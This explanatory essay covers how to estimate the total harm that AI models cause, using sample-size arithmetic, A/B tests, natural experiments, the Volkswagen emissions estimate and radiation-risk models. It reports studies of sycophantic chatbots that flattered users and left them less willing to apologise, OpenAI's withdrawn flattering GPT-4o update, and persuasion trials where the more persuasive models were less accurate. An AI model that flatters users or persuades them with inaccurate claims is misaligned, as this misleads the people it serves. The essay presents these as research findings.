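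After eight exchanges, people who had talked to the flattering model were about 1 point more convinced, on a 7-point scale, that they had been in the right. They were also about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In two further experiments with imagined conflicts, willingness fell by 28% and 21%. Telling people that the reply came from an AI did not reduce the effect.

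The researchers did not check whether anyone later apologised. They also did not include a group that talked to nobody, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from flattery making people stubborn and how much from the other model making them more conciliatory.

People seem to act on what chatbots tell them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later said they had followed its advice. The advice did not improve their wellbeing. The 75% is not q either, because some of them would have done the same anyway.

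A longer trial found a weaker effect. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. At the end, the flattered group rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 SD. The flattered group spent just as much time with other people.

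The trial measured many outcomes, and several did not change, including how well people felt others understood them and how open they were to being wrong. The researchers had planned to treat social satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so the finding needs replication. They also chose topics where flattery could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The average effect would probably be smaller in ordinary use, where many questions are about recipes or spreadsheets.

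### Political persuasion

The largest trials have measured whether chatbots can change political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. Participants rated how much they agreed with a political statement before and after talking to a chatbot that tried to change their mind. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

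Opinions moved by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale when the researchers simply told the models to be as persuasive as they could, and by 10.6 points when they told the models to give plenty of facts and evidence. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people kept 36% to 42% of the original shift, or roughly 4 points.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports similar trials around elections in the US, Canada and Poland. In the US trial, more than 2,300 people talked to a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the average effect of a political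 advert.

A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. It found that AI was more persuasive than the experts, which suggests that the earlier results were not due to weak competition.

All these trials measure how persuasive a chatbot is when someone instructs it to persuade. An ordinary conversation about politics could have a much smaller effect. Participants in the election trials also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which may have made them warier. An experiment on economic misconceptions, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that people are harder to persuade when they think the chatbot is biased. An assistant that people trust might therefore have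 more influence than one they know is campaigning.

To put these results into the harm equation, someone would also have to decide which changes of opinion are harmful and measure those separately.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose researchers compare two groups of n people each and want to detect an effect of d standard deviations. Even if the treatment did nothing, the two averages would differ by chance, typically by about √(2/n) standard deviations. This typical difference is called the standard error.

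Researchers normally call a result statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, half of all trials would miss it. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, it has to be a further 0.84 standard errors from zero, or 2.8 in total:

d = 2.8 × √(2/n)

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives:

n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 16 / d²

Halving the effect therefore quadruples the number of people needed. The last column of the table uses the $100 that the MIT and OpenAI trial paid each person who finished:

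| Effect (d) | People per group | Payments for two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 178 | $36,000 |
| 0.2 | 400 | $80,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | $320,000 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 | $1.3 million |
| 0.02 | 40,000 | $8 million |
| 0.01 | 160,000 | $32 million |

Most of the wellbeing trials had a few hundred people in each group, so they could reliably detect only effects of about 0.2 or larger. An effect of 0.02 could still matter across a billion users, but these trials would almost always miss it. A finding of "no significant effect" is therefore weak evidence of safety, and the 95% range is more informative.

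Researchers can detect smaller effects with the same number of people by also measuring those people before the trial. Someone who is lonely at the start will usually be lonely at the end, and adjusting for this removes much of the random variation. The trial of warm and cold chatbots had about 800 people on each side of its main comparison. By the formula, a trial of that size could detect an effect of 0.14, but the trial's reported range implies that it could detect about 0.07, as if it had four times as many people. Even with the same gain, detecting an effect of 0.01 would take about 40,000 people in each group.

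Small trials also tend to overestimate the effects they detect. Zhao and colleagues planned their trial to detect an effect of 0.3, but surveying people several times helped them detect one of 0.10. If the true effect were 0.05, a trial with the same precision would produce a significant result only about one time in five, and those results would average about 0.11, more than double the true effect. The finding may be right, but 0.10 is more likely to be too high than too low.

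Rare outcomes need even larger trials. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial in Kenya in which some clinicians had help from a language model. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without AI. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers could not rule out effects ranging from a 45% cut in the odds of failure to an 8% rise. Reliably detecting a rise from 2.0% to 2.2% would take about 80,000 patients in each group.

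The number of people a trial needs also depends heavily on what researchers randomise. In the running example, wrong refund advice raises the chance of losing money from 10% to 30%. A trial that gives one group wrong advice and the other correct advice needs only about 60 people per group, and the researchers could refund any losses.

Researchers could instead randomise the whole assistant, giving one group the faulty version and the other a corrected one. Only one conversation in 1,000 contains the wrong advice, so the faulty version raises the chance of a loss by just 0.02 percentage points per conversation. If 1% of people lose money over a return that week for other reasons, and each participant has one conversation, the trial needs about 3.9 million people in each group. Measuring the advice's effect (q) in a small trial and its frequency (p) in the logs, then multiplying them, needs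 far fewer participants, but it misses gradual effects and any harm not yet identified.

### Experiments that companies run

Technology companies routinely run trials with hundreds of thousands of people. In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some users a new version of a product and compares them with users who still have the old one. Since the company is changing its own product, it doesn't have to recruit or pay participants.

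Such tests can detect very small effects on people's emotions. For a week in 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from the feeds of randomly chosen users in an experiment involving 689,003 people (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, 2014). Users who saw fewer positive posts then used slightly fewer positive words themselves, a difference of 0.02 standard deviations.

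Many people were angry when the study came out, because Facebook had tried to change users' moods without telling them. Phang and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, think users should know about experiments on emotional wellbeing and opt in to them. Requiring people to opt in protects them, but it makes the sample smaller and less typical. Companies also often change their assistants' personalities without asking users, so a consent rule only for wellbeing studies could still let them run the same experiments as long as they did not measure the harm.

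A large sample does not help if the company measures the wrong outcome. In April 2025, OpenAI ran an A/B test of an update to GPT-4o. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), users in the test seemed to like the new version, although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update to everyone, then withdrew it days later because it was too flattering.

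The trials of flattery help explain why the test missed this. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted the flattering model more and rated its replies more highly, although it made them less willing to make up with others. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three styles of chatbot, 54.6% wanted to keep talking to the flattering one. An A/B test that measures only ratings and use will therefore tend to favour flattery.

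A company could add a short survey about loneliness, money lost or medical care delayed. If it tested a change on 10 million users and 2% of them answered, it would have 200,000 responses, more than enough to detect an effect of 0.02. But if the new version annoyed lonely users and they stopped answering, the users who still answered would look less lonely. The company would need to check that similar people had responded in both groups.

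Most A/B tests last only a few weeks. To measure slower effects, a company can keep a random group, called a holdout, on the old version for months or years. In a similar experiment, the music service Pandora gave almost 35 million listeners different numbers of adverts for 21 months (Huang, Reiley and Riabov, *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, 2018). The effect on how much people listened was three times as large as a one-month experiment would have found. Dependence on an assistant could grow in the same way, or fade as people get used to the assistant.

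A holdout requires the company to keep an old model running, and it may be wrong to keep people on a version the company believes is less safe. Users can also switch to another company's assistant. And if the harm spreads from person to person, comparing individuals will miss part of it. For example, a council that receives thousands of near-identical letters serves residents in both groups, so a company would have to randomise whole towns to measure that effect.

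When a company can't fairly force a change on people, it can randomly encourage it. Suppose it offers half its users a plainer, less flattering style, and 10% of them accept. Comparing those who accept with those who refuse would be misleading, because they are different kinds of people. Instead, the company compares everyone who got the offer with everyone who did not. If average loneliness is 0.01 SD lower among those who got it, the effect on the people who switched is:

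0.01 / 0.10 = 0.1 SD

This assumes that the offer affects people's loneliness only if they accept it. It also doesn't measure the effect on people who would never accept, and they may be the ones most attached to flattery. Because only 10% switch, the test has to detect an average effect of 0.01, which takes about 160,000 people in each group.

Outside researchers can run large trials if a company helps them. Before the 2020 US election, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues worked with Meta to pay nearly 20,000 users to stay off Facebook, some for six weeks and others for one. Their study, *The effect of deactivating Facebook and Instagram on users' emotional state* (2025), found that the longer break improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations. Zhao and colleagues used the same design, including the short break for the control group. They argue that such trials will become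 more important because people who have never used AI are getting harder to find.

### What Facebook's spread across colleges can teach

Sometimes researchers can measure an effect without running an experiment. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread to other American colleges over the next two and a half years. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin used the different starting dates to measure Facebook's effect on students, with data from a large health survey that colleges had begun running before Facebook existed.

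They compared the change in mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges that did not yet have it. Suppose the share of students reporting depression rose from 25% to 29% at the first group of colleges and from 22% to 24% at the second. The estimated effect would be 2 percentage points:

(29 − 25) − (24 − 22) = 2

This method, called difference-in-differences, allows the colleges to differ at the start and removes the influence of anything that affected all of them equally, such as a recession. With real data, the researchers estimated that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of losing a job.

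The method works only if, without Facebook, mental health would have changed in the same way at both groups of colleges. Facebook went to more selective colleges first, and if stress was already rising faster there, the estimated effect of Facebook would include that rise. The researchers looked for such a difference before Facebook arrived and found none. This supports the assumption but does not prove that the two groups' trends would have continued to match afterwards.

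The survey also did not show which students used Facebook, so the estimate is of the effect on the whole college, including students who never joined but whose friends spent more time online. That is an advantage for a regulator interested in total harm. But Facebook was then a simple site for students, so the figure may not apply to social media now.

### Natural experiments with chatbots

A similar study of AI assistants would need an event that changed some people's access but not others', plus a record of harm that covers both groups. The best-known events meet these conditions only partly:

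| Event | Possible comparison | Published uses | Main problem for measuring harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Heavy and light ChatGPT users, before and after | Timing of case reports, with no comparison group | Reached nearly everyone at once and lasted only days |
| Italy's ChatGPT ban, April 2023 | Italy and other European countries | Programmers' output | People evaded the ban; few depended on ChatGPT yet |
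| Outages | The same hours on other days | Stock trading | Usually last hours; users can switch assistants |

The effects of the GPT-4o update would probably be hard to detect, even though OpenAI changed one product suddenly and then largely changed it back. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks of flattery reduced people's social satisfaction by only 0.20 SD, so a few days would probably have had a tiny effect, and few health surveys are frequent enough to pick it up. GPT-4o also remained fairly flattering after the withdrawal, which makes the contrast between the two periods smaller.

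No published study seems to use the update to measure harm against a comparison group. The dates in the accounts Morrin and colleagues studied can't separate the update's effect from that of growing use. OpenAI is in the best position to measure the update's effect, because its A/B test randomly gave some users the new version before everyone else. If it kept the records, it could check whether those users later showed more signs of delusion or distress in their chats than other users did.

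Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and the service returned on 28 April. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days, but soon recovered as people found ways around the ban. The drop measures a benefit of ChatGPT. A study of harm could make the same comparison using records such as consumer complaints or calls to crisis lines, but ChatGPT had far fewer users in early 2023, so any change in national figures would probably be too small to detect.

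Outages are more frequent, so researchers can combine many of them. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao did this in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (2024) and found that people traded fewer shares while ChatGPT was down. The same approach might reveal other immediate effects, such as a drop in mistaken returns at a large shop. It can't measure loneliness or dependence, which take weeks to develop. Outages may also be more likely when demand is high, so comparing them with quiet hours would be misleading.

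Features released later in some countries than in others may offer a closer parallel to Facebook's spread. When OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's memory of past chats in April 2025, it gave the feature to paying subscribers in most countries but initially left out the EU and the UK. Researchers could compare how users' mental health changed in countries with and without the feature. The GPT-4o update later that month would distort this comparison less because it reached both groups. Researchers would still need health surveys that ask people which assistant they use, how often they use it and whether they pay for it, and few such surveys existed at the time.

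## Combining the evidence into one estimate

No single study covers the whole harm equation, so an evaluator has to combine figures from separate studies, each with its own errors, to estimate the total. Air pollution researchers have done this for decades, and one of their estimates is a close precedent for measuring harm that nobody can trace to a specific victim.

### Deaths from Volkswagen's excess emissions

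In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. On the road, the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that help to form ozone and fine particles. Volkswagen admitted it. Six weeks later, Barrett, Speth and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of the Volkswagen emissions control defeat device on US public health*, estimated how many Americans the extra pollution would kill. They worked along a chain from the cars to the deaths:

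| Link | Estimate, 2008–2015 | 95% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars sold | 482,000 | | EPA figures |
| Distance driven | 40.5 billion km | 39.4 to 41.6 | Sales data and a model of how Americans use and scrap cars |
| NOx per km | 0.93 g | 0.33 to 1.53 | Road tests of two cars |
| Excess NOx | 36.7 million kg | 12.3 to 61.2 | Distance × (road emissions − laboratory emissions) |
| Extra exposure to fine particles | 0.78 million person-µg/m³ | 0.075 to 2.0 | A model of air chemistry and weather |
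| Early deaths | 59 | 10 to 150 | Long-term studies of pollution and mortality |
| Cost of the deaths | $450 million | $72 million to $1.2 billion | The value of a statistical life |

The exposure figure adds up the extra particles that every American over 30 breathed. Averaged across the roughly 190 million people in that group, it equals one year of breathing an extra 0.004 micrograms per cubic metre, in air that already held about 8. The researchers multiplied this increase by the risk per microgram found in earlier studies. Fine particles accounted for 87% of the deaths and ozone for the rest.

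Nobody could identify any of the 59 people, some of whom had not yet died. Fortune (2015) reported that Barrett called the emissions "another small risk factor" on top of those everyone already has.

To get the ranges, the researchers ran a Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the calculation 10,000 times with a random value for each uncertain quantity drawn from its plausible range. They used the middle result as their estimate. Better distance data would hardly have helped, because distance could be wrong by only about 3%, while emissions per kilometre could be wrong by about two-thirds.

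The range didn't account for some sources of error. For example, the air model used weather and emissions data from 2005 and 2006, and the researchers assumed that all fine particles are equally toxic. *Public health impact and economic costs of Volkswagen's lack of compliance* (2016) used a simpler EPA model and estimated that one year's driving caused 5 to 50 deaths. Barrett and colleagues' estimate of 14 deaths from fine particles for 2015 falls within that range. This is only a partial check, because the two studies probably relied on similar evidence about particles and mortality and could share an error.

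Decades of research supported the link between particles and deaths. The equivalent link for chatbots is q, the counterfactual effect, which only a few trials have measured.

### From raw figures to a first total

An evaluator could follow the same approach for an AI assistant:

1. Define the harm, the people to include and the comparison case.
2. Find a source for each term of the harm equation.
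3. Correct each figure for its known errors.
4. Split users into groups if some of them both meet more harmful outputs and suffer more from each one.
5. Multiply the terms within each group and add up the groups.
6. Put a range on every term and on the total.
7. Find out which term widens the range most, and study that one next.

In the running example, the harm is the money users lose each week because the assistant gave them wrong refund advice instead of correct advice. Changing any part of that definition changes the estimate. Barrett and colleagues compared past emissions with the cars' own laboratory results, but future emissions with the legal limit, because a repaired car would have to meet that limit. The region counted also matters. According to IOP Publishing, a follow-up study of affected cars sold in Germany estimated 1,200 early deaths across Europe, only 500 of them in Germany.

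The definition must also specify whose losses count. If the shopper spends her $4 on posting a coat that the shop sends back, the money is wasted. If the shop instead keeps the $4 as a fee and does nothing in return, it gains what she loses. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK Treasury's guide to appraising government proposals, calls this kind of payment an economic transfer and does not count it as a loss to society as a whole. An estimate of harm to users would include the fee, and should be labelled as including it.

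The next table puts together the sources and corrections from earlier in the example:

| Term | Source | Raw figure | What is wrong with it | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | Company records | 1 billion | Nothing, if the company counts conversations | 1 billion |
| p | Classifier run on logs | 1.075% | Mostly false flags | 0.1% |
| q | Trial of wrong advice | 30% lost money | 10% would have lost it anyway | 0.2 |
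| s | Users' reports | $6 | People overlook small losses | $4 |

Multiplying the raw figures gives $19.4 million a week, about 24 times the corrected total of $800,000, mostly because of the false flags.

The terms also have to describe the same kind of output. If the classifier counts vague advice as wrong but the trial tested only outright false statements, p includes many replies to which q doesn't apply, and the product will probably be too high.

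*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) offers another way to estimate p when a fault is too rare to show up in a sample of logs. Its method estimates each prompt's chance of a harmful reply without generating a huge number of replies, and the paper reports that these estimates can predict both the worst case and the average rate on new prompts.

### How wide the range should be

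Suppose the evaluator is 95% sure that the true p is within a factor of 3 of 0.001, so between about 0.0003 and 0.003. Suppose also that q and s are equally uncertain, and N is known. A factor of 3 is not especially pessimistic, because when two OpenAI researchers used public chats to predict how often the company's models would misbehave, their predictions were off by about that much on average.

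Multiplying the three highest values gives $21.6 million a week, and multiplying the three lowest gives about $30,000. That range is too wide, because the total would reach either end only if all three errors went in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they will usually partly cancel.

Analysts often assume that each term is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. A figure is then as likely to be three times too high as three times too low. As Slob (1994), in *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models*, points out, such terms need no simulation, because a desk calculator can combine them:

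combined factor = exp(√((ln 3)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 3)²)) ≈ 6.7

Dividing and multiplying $800,000 by 6.7 gives a range of roughly $0.12 million to $5.4 million a week.

The $800,000 estimate is the median of this distribution, so the true total is equally likely to be above or below it. The average is higher, at about $1.3 million, because the true total could be millions of dollars above the median but at most $800,000 below it. *The Effect Size in Uncertainty Analysis* describes the same effect in health economics, where it can inflate results if analysts start from a figure that was already an average. Someone comparing the harm with the cost of a fix would normally want the average. Barrett and colleagues reported the median. Either is fine if the evaluator says which one they are reporting.

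The formula fails if the errors are linked. Suppose the company and the trial's organisers both used a test version of the assistant that gives worse advice than the real one. Then p and q would both be too high. If their errors always moved together, the combined factor would be 11.7 instead of 6.7. Errors can also offset each other. A looser definition of "wrong advice" raises p but lowers q, because it includes milder mistakes. If both studies use that definition, the product may hardly change. When errors are linked in either way, an evaluator can run a simulation that samples the linked terms jointly.

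Even a careful range is likely to be too narrow. In *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, Shlyakhter (1994) compared experts' stated uncertainty with their later errors in physical measurements, population forecasts and energy forecasts, and found the experts overconfident. Shlyakhter suggested widening ranges by a safety factor based on past errors of the same kind. If earlier estimates of chatbot harm had needed ranges 50% wider on a logarithmic scale, the factor of 6.7 would become 17, and the range would run from about $46,000 to $14 million. The right safety factor is unknown because nobody yet has a record of such estimates.

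This kind of caution has a limit, because a range that allows for every conceivable assumption is too wide to be useful. The National Academies' *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) warns that ignoring uncertainty makes a misleading estimate more likely. But it also describes how estimates of saccharin's power to cause cancer once varied by a factor of up to ten billion, though only when analysts included models that most experts thought biologically implausible.

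The evaluator should not widen the range to cover different choices of comparison case. The $200,000 total from the comparison with a web search estimates a different quantity, so the evaluator should report it separately, with its own range.

### Which study would narrow the range most

The evaluator can now work out how much each study would reduce the uncertainty. Reviewing 16,000 chats by hand, as described earlier, would reduce the uncertainty in p to a factor of about 1.4. A trial with 1,000 people in each group would put q between about 0.17 and 0.23. That is an uncertainty factor of only 1.2, but 1.5 is safer because people in a trial may check advice more or less carefully than they do at home. A survey that asks people how much they lost might bring s only to within a factor of 2, because it would miss losses that nobody noticed.

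| New study | Combined factor afterwards | Range for H per week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | $0.12 million to $5.4 million |
| Review of chats (p to within 1.4) | 4.9 | $0.16 million to $3.9 million |
| Trial (q to within 1.5) | 5.0 | $0.16 million to $4.0 million |
| Survey (s to within 2) | 5.5 | $0.15 million to $4.4 million |
| All three | 2.4 | $0.33 million to $1.9 million |

The review of chats narrows the range most, but only the company can do it. Outsiders can run the trial, which narrows the range nearly as much. Neither helps much alone, because the other two terms are still uncertain by a factor of 3.

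Some terms are usually more uncertain than others. Suppose the company has already reviewed its chats and surveyed its users, but q comes from one small study of a different kind of advice and could be wrong by a factor of 5. The combined factor is then about 6.0. Perfect knowledge of p would reduce it only to 5.8, so the company could improve its classifier and learn almost nothing more about the total. The trial would reduce the factor to 2.4.

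### When vulnerable users get more bad advice

The estimate so far uses one average p and one average q for everybody, and it can be badly wrong even when both averages are right. Suppose 5% of users are more vulnerable than the rest, perhaps because they are in debt or under stress. They ask the assistant about money more often, so they get more wrong advice, and they are less likely to check it. Suppose also that everyone has the same number of conversations and that the average loss is $4 in both groups.

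| Group | p | q | Harmful outputs a week | Extra losses a week | Cost a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of users | 0.0005 | 0.18 | 475,000 | 85,500 | $342,000 |
| 5% of users | 0.0105 | 0.58 | 525,000 | 304,500 | $1,218,000 |
| Everyone | 0.001 (average) | 0.20 (average) | 1,000,000 | 390,000 | $1,560,000 |

The averages are the same as before, but the total has almost doubled, from $800,000 to $1.56 million. The vulnerable 5% suffer 78% of the losses. In general:

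average of (p × q) = average p × average q + covariance of p and q

The covariance measures how much p and q rise together across users. Here it is 0.00019, nearly as large as the product of the averages, 0.0002. If the covariance were negative, the simple estimate would be too high. This could happen if the heaviest users encountered the most errors but had also learned to double-check.

The mistake is averaging q over users instead of over harmful outputs. More than half of the harmful outputs go to vulnerable people, so the average over outputs is 0.39, and 0.001 × 0.39 gives the right total. A trial on a random sample of users will therefore measure the wrong q. It would also include only about 50 vulnerable people in a group of 1,000, too few for a precise estimate. A better trial would recruit many more vulnerable people, then weight the results for vulnerable and other users by each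 group's share of harmful outputs.

There is some evidence that exposure and vulnerability go together. Sharma and colleagues also rated how vulnerable each Claude user seemed, and found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one conversation in 300. The more vulnerable the user seemed, the more often the conversation had moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, judgments or actions. Among conversations with that potential, signs that the distortion had happened were also more common when the user seemed more vulnerable. Emotional attachment to Claude and treating it as an authority followed broadly the same pattern.

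Language models made all these ratings from the same transcripts, so a conversation that sounded troubled may have scored high on everything. The comparison also doesn't measure q, because vulnerable users may have been more likely to hold false beliefs before they talked to Claude. Still, it is a good reason not to assume a single average is safe to use.

Professional judgment can help decide on the groups. Kempermann and colleagues had their judge give separate ratings for how likely a reply was to harm a particular user and how severe the harm would be. Advice to take on a large debt, for example, is much riskier for someone with no income. Scores like these can help show which groups may need their own q, but a score from 1 to 7 isn't a probability, so it can't go straight into the equation.

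*Uncertainty and Variability Analysis in Multiplicative Risk Models* (Rai and Krewski, 1998) sets out a framework that handles differences between people, or variability, separately from uncertainty. Vulnerable users have a q of 0.58 and others 0.18, and this variability would remain however much research was done. There is also uncertainty about whether 0.58 should be 0.4, which a larger trial would reduce. An evaluator who used a single range for q, from 0.18 to 0.58, to cover both groups would be treating variability as uncertainty and would still get the total wrong.

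### Valuing harms other than money

Adding deaths, illness and lost money requires a common unit. For deaths, governments use the value of a statistical life. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (Hubbell and Krupnick, 2026) gives this example: if people will pay $10 on average to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, then 100,000 people would together pay $1 million to prevent one expected death. Economists estimate these amounts from surveys and from real choices, such as taking a safer job or buying a safer car.

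The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated) values a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025. If each of the million wrong answers a week in the running example were about medicines instead of refunds, and carried a one-in-a-million chance of death, one person a week would die on average. The weekly harm would be $14.2 million, or $14.20 per wrong answer. The $14.2 million figure is not what anyone would pay to save a known person. *The Green Book* makes the same point about the UK's version, and adds that leaving this value out would in effect value safety at zero.

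For illness, the usual unit is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. One QALY is a year in full health, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction of one. If bad advice delays someone's treatment and leaves their health at 0.8 instead of 1 for three months, they lose 0.05 QALYs (0.2 × 0.25). If this happened to 10,000 people a week, the weekly loss would be 500 QALYs.

The WELLBY, a newer unit, may suit loneliness or dependence better. It is a change of one point in life satisfaction, on a 0-to-10 scale, for one person for one year. If a flattering assistant lowered the life satisfaction of a million people by 0.1 points for three months, the loss would be 25,000 WELLBYs. But most chatbot trials measure loneliness or mood on other scales, and converting their results to WELLBYs would require a further assumption about how these affect life satisfaction.

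Evaluators could also ask users what they would pay to avoid a harm. *The Green Book* considers such surveys unreliable and recommends them only when there is no good evidence from what people buy. They seem especially weak for an assistant's hidden errors, since someone who has never noticed a wrong answer has little basis for putting a price on one. Richer people can also pay more for the same protection, so using each person's figure would make harm to the poor look small. UK appraisals instead use averages from representative samples for deaths and QALYs.

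Some harms should be reported in their natural units. *The Green Book* tells officials to use money where they can, other numbers where they can't, and words if the evidence supports neither. A false belief or a shift in political opinion has no accepted price, so an evaluator could report "480,000 people a week adopted a false belief" next to the money total without adding the two. Barrett and colleagues reported about 120,000 days of slightly restricted activity without pricing them, because they expected deaths to make up over 90% of the cost. Even when a harm has a price, also reporting the number of deaths or QALYs lets readers apply a different price.

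In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It argued that its past figures had given the public "a false sense of precision", according to Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026), and said it would resume once its models were good enough. A spokesperson said that not pricing health effects did not mean ignoring them.

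Hubbell, who led the development of the EPA's software for these estimates, and Krupnick reply that the agency had published ranges for decades and still gives dollar figures for what rules cost companies, which are also uncertain. They seem right on this. A wide range avoids false precision, and leaving the benefit blank next to a firm cost figure makes it look like zero. Outside researchers still make such estimates. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* put the health cost of repealing vehicle and power plant standards at about $780 billion.

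### When logs and trials seem to disagree

Suppose a company finds from its logs that 1% of conversations contain a reply that might discourage someone from seeing a doctor. In a trial, 1,000 people then receive such replies and another 1,000 receive neutral ones, and 10% of each group put off an appointment. The company might conclude that the replies are harmless, while its critics might conclude that the trial must be wrong.

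The logs measure p and the trial measures q, so these results don't contradict each other. If q were zero, there would be no harm even with a high p.

But this trial has not shown that q is zero. With 1,000 people in each group, its 95% range is about −0.026 to 0.026. A billion conversations a week would contain 10 million of the risky replies, so the upper end allows for about 260,000 extra delayed appointments a week. The lower end would mean that the replies prevented just as many. The evaluator should use the whole range in the equation, even though the result is statistically insignificant.

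The trial may also have measured something different from what the logs count, often because many people in a trial never use the product. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a healthcare experiment in which only 17% of the patients who were offered a chatbot used it. The effects on those who did were roughly five times as large as the average effect of offering it. Logs contain only people who use the assistant, so multiplying the number of users by the average effect of offering it would give too low a total.

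The outcome measured can differ too. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that talking to a personalised chatbot made no detectable difference to people's general belief in their own abilities by the fifth session. That is reassuring about self-confidence, but it is little evidence of whether one piece of bad advice cost somebody money.

The harm may instead be concentrated in a few people. If a kind of reply makes 5% of users lonelier by 0.2 SD and does nothing to the rest, the average effect is 0.01 SD. A trial would need about 160,000 people in each group to detect an effect that small. If there are many reports of serious harm but trials find nothing, the harm may be concentrated in this way, or the product may be harmless but have so many users that some fall ill by coincidence. A trial limited to vulnerable people, with careful safeguards, could help distinguish these two explanations.

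Sometimes two studies measure the same term and get different answers, as with people's willingness to follow advice. In the UK trial by Luettgau and colleagues, 75% of people said they had followed GPT-4o's personal advice. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 people chose how to invest a pension and received an AI recommendation. For every extra point of distance between someone's first choice and the recommendation, about 0.93 points remained after they received it, so the advice seems to have moved people very little. Neither the choice of model nor an added explanation made a detectable difference.

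The gap may come from the subject, or from asking people what they did instead of observing it. For refund advice, an evaluator should probably give more weight to observed choices about money, though choosing a pension is a much bigger decision than returning a coat.

If two estimates are relevant and their ranges overlap, the evaluator can combine them, giving more weight to the more precise one. The standard method is to average the logarithms of the estimates, weighting each by 1 divided by the square of the logarithm of its uncertainty factor. For example, a q of 0.2 known to within a factor of 1.5 and a q of 0.1 known to within a factor of 3 combine to about 0.18.

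Averaging two estimates assumes that they differ only by chance. When they rest on different assumptions, and nobody knows which are right, the average may be a figure that neither side believes. The EPA faced this problem with two major studies of fine particles and mortality. Hubbell and Krupnick recall that it published a separate estimate of benefits from each study and told readers not to average them.

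An outside record of the total can sometimes show whether the estimate is right. The running example implies 200,000 extra losses a week. Suppose large shops' records showed that mistaken returns had risen by only 20,000 a week since the assistant came out, after allowing for other causes and for shops not covered. Then p or q, or their product across groups, would be about ten times too high, and the evaluator should look for the error before publishing any total.

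## When many small harms should not simply be added

Multiplying an average harm by a billion conversations works well for refund advice, because a trial can measure the effect of one wrong answer, and each wrong answer causes its own financial loss. Multiplying is riskier when researchers have studied only large exposures and assume that a small one does proportionate damage. Radiation safety depends on that assumption, and experts have argued about it for decades.

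### Linear and threshold models

Radiation harms people in two ways. A very high dose can burn the skin, but a dose below a certain threshold won't burn it at all. Cancer depends on chance. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assumes that any dose adds something to the risk of cancer, and that half the dose adds half as much. This is the linear no-threshold model. If a is the extra risk per unit of dose and T is the threshold, the two models are:

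linear: extra risk = a × dose

threshold: extra risk = 0 up to T, then a × (dose − T)

Nearly all countries base their radiation rules on advice from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body. In *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007), it put the combined risk of cancer and inherited disease at about 5% per sievert, a unit of dose. Suppose a billion people each receive an extra 10 millionths of a sievert, roughly what they get from natural sources in a day and a half. Each person's extra risk is 1 in 2 million, and the linear model gives 500 cases:

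1,000,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.05 = 500

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) advises against calculating cancer deaths from "trivial individual doses", even though it accepts the linear model of radiation risk. It does add up doses across a population to compare ways of protecting people, and ICRP (2021) still calls that total a valuable tool.

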